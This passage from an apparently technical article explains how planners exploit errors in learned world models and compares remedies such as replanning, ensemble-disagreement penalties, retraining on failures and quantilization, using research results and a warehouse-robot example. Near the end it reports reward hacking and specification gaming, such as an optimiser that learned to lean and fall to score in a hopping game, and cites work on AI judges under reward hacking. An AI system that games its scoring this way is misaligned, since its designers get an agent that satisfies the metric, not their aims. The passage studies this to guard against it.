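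When Sommer and Schilling inspected the failures, they found that this world model predicted success for grasps that missed, simulating the cube as attached to the arm. A careless grasp could therefore score as well as a careful one, so the planner didn't favour careful ones. They had limited the planner to actions within a few standard deviations of those in the training data, to keep it where the model was reliable, but this didn't prevent the problem. They point out that a better search can't correct such an error. They don't report how many of the failures this error caused.

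*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) measured the difference between accuracy on past data and accuracy on the planner's options. The task was to push a T-shaped block onto a target. One network learned from 164 demonstrations both to imitate the demonstrators and to predict the results of actions. Another version also learned from the results of randomly altered actions.

The two versions predicted about equally well on the demonstrators' own actions in unseen recordings, with errors of 0.011 and 0.012 on a standardised scale. On random actions, the version trained only on demonstrations had an error of 0.025 in predicting the block, compared with 0.007 for the other version. Its error was slightly higher than the 0.023 that would have come from assuming that the agent did nothing. Testing only on recorded actions would not have revealed this difference between the two versions.

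Planning made the version trained only on demonstrations much worse at covering the target with the block. Pandya measured the largest share of the target that the block covered at any point in each trial. This share averaged 72.1% when the version acted by imitation, without planning. When it used its predictions to choose among 256 candidate plans, the average fell to 43.8%, or to 21.3% if each search started from the previous plan.

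In one case that Pandya illustrates, the two versions each chose a 12-step plan from the same 256 candidates, and neither plan moved the block. The version with the broader training also still overestimated how well the plans it chose would work. It predicted that they would bring the block and the agent closer to their goals by 10.9 pixels on the planner's scale, but they achieved only 1.2.

To locate the problem, Pandya kept the candidate plans from the version with broader training but scored them with the physics simulator instead of the learned model. Average coverage rose by 12.2 percentage points. Using the simulator to help propose candidates, while the learned model still scored them, made no detectable difference. This suggests that good candidates were available but the learned model failed to pick them out. Prediction errors weren't the only problem, though, since searches that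 started from the previous plan reached only 49.4% coverage even when the exact simulator was used for both proposing and scoring.

### Which errors change the choice

Wrong predictions do no harm if the best action still ranks first. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tests this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers that describe each state matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The other six describe irrelevant things, such as a colour and some wandering objects.

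The researchers started with a perfect model and added random noise to its predictions. One model had noise only in the irrelevant numbers, while another had most of its noise in the relevant ones. Their total prediction errors were almost identical, 0.151 and 0.152, but the planner reached the goal 97% of the time with the first model and 37% with the second.

Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success (−1 would mean that lower error always went with more success). The correlation was −0.84 for decision-relevant prediction error, which counts only errors in the numbers that matter for the task. Small errors even in these numbers were often harmless, because the planner rounds positions to the nearest square. Relevant errors did more damage when the planner searched further ahead, as the simulation lemma would suggest.

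The task determines which errors matter. In a second version of the game, the colour showed which of two squares was the goal and which was a trap. Noise in the colour had been harmless before, but now a model with it led to success only 82% of the time. A model with noise in another number still led to success 97% of the time, although its total error was slightly higher.

An error can also make a good plan look bad, which is the opposite of exploitation. One network was trained on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. It predicted that the agent would still not have the key after picking it up, so every plan that went through the door seemed bound to fail. The agent stayed on the wrong side of the wall and never reached the goal. This failure, too, was hard to foresee from the average errors.

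These experiments used random noise in a tiny world, and the planner had access to the exact value of every state. Decision-relevant error was also a poor predictor of success for the seven models that the team trained from data. The model with the lowest value of this error reached the goal in only 4% of trials. Its training had ignored the irrelevant numbers, and its simulated futures drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

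## Ways to limit the damage from simulator errors

The warehouse robot lost 35 minutes because its planner chose a route through a wall that was missing from the map. Its engineers could have the robot check its position and replan as it moves. They could also build several maps and avoid routes where the maps differ, correct the map after each collision, or keep the robot to routes that people already use. Each remedy works against some errors and has a drawback, such as added computing time, real collisions, or missed fast routes.

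### Replanning after every step

Model predictive control, in which a robot plans again after every step, works well against small errors. Suppose the robot's model predicts that each step will cover 10 cm, but a real step covers 9 cm. If the robot plans 20 steps to a target 2 metres away and carries them all out without measuring its progress, it stops 20 cm short. If it measures the remaining distance after every step, it will be 2 cm away after 22 steps, and a short final step will bring it within 2 mm.

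Replanning updates the robot's estimate of where it is but leaves errors in its model uncorrected. When the warehouse robot reaches the wall, the fastest route on its map still goes straight ahead, so it will keep trying to drive through unless it also adds the wall to its map.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) measured how much replanning helps on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. In its main world model, one network, trained on video, turns each image into a list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change those numbers. The planner received an image of the finished task, searched over sequences of actions, and scored each sequence by how close any of its simulated states came to that image. An expert needs between 16 and 53 steps for these tasks, typically about 33.

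| Target | Steps simulated | New observations | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished task | 5 | only at the start | 23% |
| Finished task | 5 | after every step | 30% |
| Finished task | 30 | only at the start | 36% |
| Finished task | 30, with the same computation as 5 | after every step | 47% |
| Finished task | 30, with six times the computation | after every step | 52% |
| Subgoals five steps ahead | 5 | after every step | 76% |

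Replanning helped only a little when the planner simulated five steps, and considerably more when it simulated thirty. With the same computation, the planner could compare only 17 thirty-step sequences at a time instead of 100 five-step ones, but its success rate still rose from 30% to 47%.

### Short foresight with a perfect model

To see how many of the failures came from prediction errors, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the physics simulator, which predicts every outcome exactly. The planner still simulated five steps, and it succeeded 92% of the time when its target was five steps ahead but only 41% when the target was twenty steps ahead. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so better predictions would hardly have helped there.

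Five-step plans can fail when the target is twenty steps away because the planner picks the plan that gets closest to the target, while the right plan may begin by moving away, for example to bring the gripper into position before a grasp. In the drawer-closing task, with a target twenty steps away, the expert's next five steps scored worse than about 75% of random sequences. When the model simulated all twenty steps, the expert's sequence beat all 100 random ones. A prediction network 81 times larger made better predictions but didn't make five-step plans useful over longer distances.

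Errors grow over a longer simulation, which limits how far ahead a planner can safely simulate. In these experiments, simulating further ahead usually helped more than the extra errors hurt. But without new observations, success at closing a door fell from 85% to 35% when the planner simulated thirty steps instead of five. Model errors also reduced the benefit of simulating further ahead. On eight of the tasks, going from five to twenty steps with the same amount of computation raised success from 17% to 29% with the learned model and from 4% to 46% with the exact simulator, although the two planners measured distance differently.

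Nearby subgoals gave by far the best result, but they came from an expert's run of the same episode. Finding such subgoals without an expert is still an open problem.

Another option is to score the end of a short plan by a learned estimate of how many steps remain to the goal. Sommer and Schilling tested this in a simulated pair of rooms, where a goal just behind the wall may require a long detour through the doorway. A standard planner looked 25 steps ahead for goals 100 steps away. Replacing plain distance with the learned estimate raised its success from 13% to 73% with one world model but lowered it from 52% to 49% with another. On an arm-reaching task, the learned estimate lowered the same planner's success from 99% to 88% with the first world model. The estimate can have errors of its own, and the planner will exploit those too.

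### Penalising disagreement

Planning researchers had combined short simulations with several models for years before these experiments. PETS (2018) trains several networks on the agent's data and averages their predicted returns. MBPO (2019) starts many short simulations from states the agent has actually visited, so errors have little time to build up. It also learns to estimate the return after each simulation ends, which reduces the problem of looking only a few steps ahead.

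MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, are for agents that must learn from a fixed set of records and can't test their plans. They use several models to detect where the predictions are unreliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common measure of disagreement. If M models predict f₁ to f_M for action a in state s, and μ is their average, then

u(s, a) = (1/M) · Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

This is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. The planner then replaces the predicted reward r̂ by

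r̂(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. MOPO subtracts a penalty of this general form, though it measures uncertainty differently. MOReL instead ends the simulated future with a very low reward as soon as the models disagree by more than a set amount.

Suppose the warehouse robot has four models that predict travel times in minutes. Shorter times are better, so the robot adds the penalty to the predicted time. The table uses λ = 0.1.

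| | Predictions | Mean | Disagreement u | Mean + 0.1u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual route | 14, 15, 15, 16 | 15 | 0.5 | 15.05 |
| Route through the wall, if one model includes the wall | 5, 5, 5, 40 | 13.75 | 229.7 | 36.7 |
| Route through the wall, if no model includes it | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If one model includes the wall, the average alone still favours driving into it, but the penalty prevents this, in this case with λ as low as 0.006. If no model includes the wall, no value of λ helps.

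The penalty resembles shrinkage because it lowers the least reliable estimates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) looks for an alternative to such penalties and relates them to a "soft" version of robust Markov decision processes.

Pessimism also makes the agent avoid good options. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy avoids situations with little data, even if their true value is high. If the five-minute route really is open and the one model with a wall is wrong, the robot will take the 15-minute route every day and never learn that the shorter one is open.

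### When the models are wrong together

Disagreement between models is useful only if it is large where the prediction errors are large. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested this with five versions of a world model, trained from different random starting points. The correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 for actions like those of a policy that performs the task, but only 0.03 for random actions. A planner's search produces many unusual actions. These are where a warning is most needed, but disagreement is least reliable for them. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close a situation is to the training data ranked the errors more accurately.

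The size of the disagreement can also badly understate the simulator's error. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a published world model for a four-legged robot. Even one step ahead, the typical error was about 13 times what the spread of the model's five prediction networks implied (174 times in squared error). One reason is that the five networks share 89% of their parameters. Another is that the published method feeds all five the same average prediction at every step, which stops their differences from building up. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised the share of true outcomes inside the predicted range at 100 steps from 4.6% to 33%.

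Training five separate models helped, but the spread of their predictions was still too narrow. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of the same world model, the range from five independent models contained the true outcome 15% of the time at 100 steps, whereas a correct range would contain it 68% of the time. A larger λ would fix this only if the spread were too small by the same factor everywhere. Because the factor can change with the length of the simulation, someone has to measure real errors at each length and correct the spread separately. This correction worked in only 17 of 36 cases for a model that had not seen the test episodes.

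The reason that independent training isn't enough is that the models may learn the same mistake from the same data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) works out the effect for groups of AI judges, and the calculation applies equally to groups of simulators. Suppose J models have errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ. Then their expected disagreement is

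σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

and the variance of the error in their average prediction is

σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ]/J

With five models and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.8σ² and the average has an error variance of 0.2σ². With a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to a tenth of that, 0.08σ², while the error variance of the average more than quadruples to 0.92σ². Detecting a mistake that all the models make requires comparing their predictions with something outside the group, such as a real measurement.

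*Wrong Together* (2026) found this pattern in language models that stand in for human survey respondents. Among the comparisons that the researchers could settle, 63.7% of the simulated answers were invalid. After they sent the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement to real people, 54.8% of the remaining simulated answers were invalid. Disagreement helped to find errors, but most errors went undetected because the models agreed too closely on them. Only a correction based on real answers reduced the error itself.

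The four warehouse models could easily fail in the same way if engineers trained them all on the same recorded trips, which contain no collisions.

### Retraining on the planner's failures

The most direct remedy is to let the planner act, record what happens, and correct the model. This idea goes back to Dyna, an architecture for learning and planning that Richard Sutton described in 1991. Sommer and Schilling applied it, in rounds of four steps, to the world models that had wrongly predicted success for missed grasps.

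1. Run the current planner on the training tasks and record the results, including the failures. They recorded 3,600 episodes per round.
2. Mix these recordings in equal parts with the original expert data.
3. Train the world model a little further on the mixture, with a penalty that keeps its encoding of images close to the old one.
4. Train the planner again with the corrected model.

Sommer and Schilling ran two rounds and reported whichever scored better on separate validation tasks. The table gives success on the shorter cube task.

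| World model | Before | After | Round reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | first |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | second |

The failure rate of the weaker model, PLDM, fell by more than half. LeWorldModel gained only 2.3 percentage points, though it falsely predicted successful grasps much less often. A second round raised PLDM's validation score from 83.25 to 90.33 but didn't improve LeWorldModel's, which was 93.00 after the first round and 92.75 after the second. Sommer and Schilling say it is still an open question when a planner will find new errors to exploit.

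The planner's own failures are especially useful data because they show which simulator errors its search finds. A warehouse robot driving random routes would need about 1,000 trips on average to discover the missing wall, while a planner that compares 10,000 routes will almost certainly discover it on the first trip. But if the map has five such gaps, the robot may need five collisions, because correcting one gap makes a route through the next look best.

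An easier way to get corrections is to try variations on recorded actions before any planner runs. Pandya did this for the block-pushing task. From every fourth recorded state, the simulator replayed the demonstrator's next eight actions with random changes, producing about 48,000 more examples of what actions do. With these examples, the planner's average coverage of the target rose from 43.8% to 78.4%, and the share of trials with more than 95% coverage rose from 1.8% to 32.8%. A policy that only imitated the demonstrators, with no world model, averaged 78.3% coverage and exceeded 95% in 23.3% of trials. Planning therefore went from performing worse than imitation to performing modestly better. The method depended on a simulator that could return to exactly the same state many times, which is difficult with a real robot and block.

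### Choosing among a trusted policy's proposals

Engineers can also leave the model unchanged and limit what the planner may choose. They first train a policy to imitate competent behaviour. At each step, the policy proposes a few actions, the world model simulates them, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted result. The planner can't choose a wild plan that exploits an error in the model if the policy never proposes it.

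Alrasheed and colleagues tried this with π₀, a network that turns images and written instructions into robot actions. On their 16 tasks, π₀ alone succeeded 65% of the time. When the world model chose among eight of π₀'s proposals, success rose to 77%, and no task got worse. The target was again a subgoal from an expert's run. An untrained world model did worse than π₀ alone, so the improvement came from the trained model's learned predictions. On the seven tasks where π₀ had the most room to improve, the learned model achieved 82% of the exact simulator's gain with the same kind of proposals.

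Choosing among proposals helps only if at least one of them is good. If each proposal has a 30% chance of being good, eight independent proposals will include at least one good one 94% of the time. If the chance is zero, adding proposals doesn't help. When the robot had to pull a handle, π₀ failed all 20 trials, both on its own and when the exact simulator chose among its proposals. On four tasks with new objects or movements, choosing among proposals raised success only from 2.5% to 6.2%.

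Limiting the search can also exclude good actions. On four variations of familiar tasks, π₀ succeeded in 25% of trials, and choosing among its proposals raised this to 49%. A planner that searched freely with the same world model, and also used subgoals from an expert, succeeded in 99%. The model was reliable enough for free search in that setting, and limiting the search to π₀'s proposals roughly halved the success rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods generate their options differently.

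A looser restriction is to search near the policy's action, and only when something seems to be going wrong. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor to estimate whether a robot's policy is still making progress. If progress stalls, a planner tries variations on the policy's proposed actions, based on how earlier recorded actions varied. The robot carries out the first part of the best sequence and then returns control to the policy. The planner takes 108 milliseconds per intervention, fast enough for the robot to keep moving.

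In simulation, this raised the average success of a strong existing policy on ten tasks from 72.6% to 81.5%. The policy succeeds 98% of the time on the standard version of these tasks, so the team made them harder by changing the starting positions of the arm and objects. On a real robot arm, success with a different policy rose from 40% to 60%. The monitor had to learn from labelled runs of the policy, including failures, with 200 runs for each simulated task. Crosby and colleagues say that staying close to past actions reduces exploitation of the world model but doesn't eliminate it.

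### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a more general restriction, the quantilizer, in 2015. It starts from a base distribution D over actions, such as how often a competent person would take each one. It ranks the actions by predicted value, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random, with the same relative frequencies as in D. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best 10% of the distribution. With q = 1, it imitates D. As q approaches 0, it becomes an ordinary optimiser limited to actions that D includes.

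The method limits the harm from errors without anyone having to know where the errors are. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks action a. An action in the top fraction has its probability divided by q, and every other action has a probability of zero. (An action on the boundary falls in between.) So for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does but the model doesn't predict, and suppose that h(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

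Σ Q(a) · h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the base distribution's expected harm. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 does at most 100 times as much (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same protection has a higher predicted value than a quantilizer. Suppose we know only that the base distribution D has an expected harm of at most c. If a rule picks some action a with probability greater than D(a)/q, all the harm might come from that action. With h(a) = c/D(a), the base distribution's expected harm is exactly c, but the rule's is greater than c/q. So a rule that guarantees an expected harm of at most c/q must keep each action's probability at or below D(a)/q. To maximize predicted value, it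 must give the actions predicted to be best as much probability as this cap allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

Choosing only among actions the policy proposes limits the harm a planner can do. If the policy proposes eight actions, the chosen one can't do more harm than all eight combined, and that total is on average eight times the harm from a single proposal. So for a single decision, the planner can do at most eight times as much expected harm as the policy would alone, however wrong the world model is.

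Suppose the warehouse robot's base distribution is a random choice among all routes, one in a thousand of which goes through the missing wall. Times are in minutes.

| q | Chance of hitting the wall | Average simulated time | Average actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 11.4 | 14.9 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 5.0 | 40.0 |

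The chance of hitting the wall is exactly 1/q times the base level, because the routes through the wall have the best simulated times and so are always in the top fraction. With q = 0.05, the robot gets most of the benefit of planning and rarely hits the wall.

### The limits of quantilization

The engineers can fill in the last column of that table only if they know about the wall. Otherwise they see only the simulated times, which keep improving as q gets smaller. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected harm. If the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may have a one-in-10,000 chance, which could be unacceptable.

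Quantilization also protects less when an agent makes many decisions in a row. If the agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole ten-step plans limits the factor to 10, but the agent must then rank complete plans, and it can't pick an exceptionally good action at every step. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

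The assumption that h(a) is never negative matters too. Suppose the model misses a benefit of 1,000 from one common action and a harm of 1,000 from another. If the harmful action has the higher predicted value, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 may pick it every time, even though the average unpredicted effect of the base distribution is zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that when unpredicted effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has a guaranteed minimum performance. If they can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitation or full optimisation has the best guarantee.

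Carey also tested quantilizers in three games where the score poorly matched the designer's aims. These games involve reward hacking rather than model exploitation, but the calculation is the same. In one game, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned, so an ordinary optimiser learned to lean over and fall. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human demonstrations.

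Quantilizers did better than the optimiser in all three games. Compared with imitating all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only to video pinball, not to the hopping game. The amount of data was probably one difficulty. There were 380 demonstrations for pinball, so the top 1% contained only about four, compared with 38 for the hopping game.

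### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in what happens the first time the model is seriously wrong.

| Remedy | Real trials | Protection against a first, irreversible mistake | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | None beforehand, but the agent must observe results as it acts | Only if the agent notices the problem in time | Computing time |
| Penalty for disagreement | None beyond the existing records | Good if the models disagree there, none if they share the error | Good options that the records rarely cover |
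| Retraining on failures | Many, including failures | None | The cost of the trials and failures |
| Choosing among N proposals | Those needed to train the policy | At most N times the policy's expected harm per decision | Good actions that the policy doesn't propose |
| Quantilization | Enough to establish a safe base distribution | At most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm | Some of the predicted gain |

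When mistakes do little harm, retraining is usually the best option because it removes the error. The warehouse robot loses 40 minutes on one trip with a collision, and from then on its planner can find 12-minute routes. Including that trip, 100 trips take about 1,230 minutes. With q = 0.05 and no correction to the map, they would take about 1,300 minutes, and the robot would hit the wall twice on average.

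Replanning and retraining can't protect a robot from an irreversible mistake, because it has to survive the mistake before either can help. Penalizing plans on which the engineers' models disagree can prevent a collision with a wall, for example, but only if at least one model includes the wall, and the engineers can't be sure that one does. Restricting the robot to familiar routes doesn't require anyone to detect the error, so it is the safer choice when there is a long record of harmless behaviour to imitate.

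The remedies can also conflict. A penalty for disagreement keeps the agent out of unfamiliar situations, but retraining needs data from those situations. Engineers can avoid the conflict by applying the penalty only where a mistake would be permanent, and by collecting failures in a test area or at low speed.

The right amount of restriction depends on how bad the worst mistake would be. In the warehouse, q = 0.05 is about right when hitting the wall means a 40-minute trip. If a collision did damage equivalent to 1,000 minutes, the best value of q would be about 0.3, and the average trip, with damage counted in minutes, would rise from 13 minutes to about 18. If it did damage equivalent to 10,000 minutes, the best value would be 1, and the robot should pick its routes at random instead of using the map to find a fast one.
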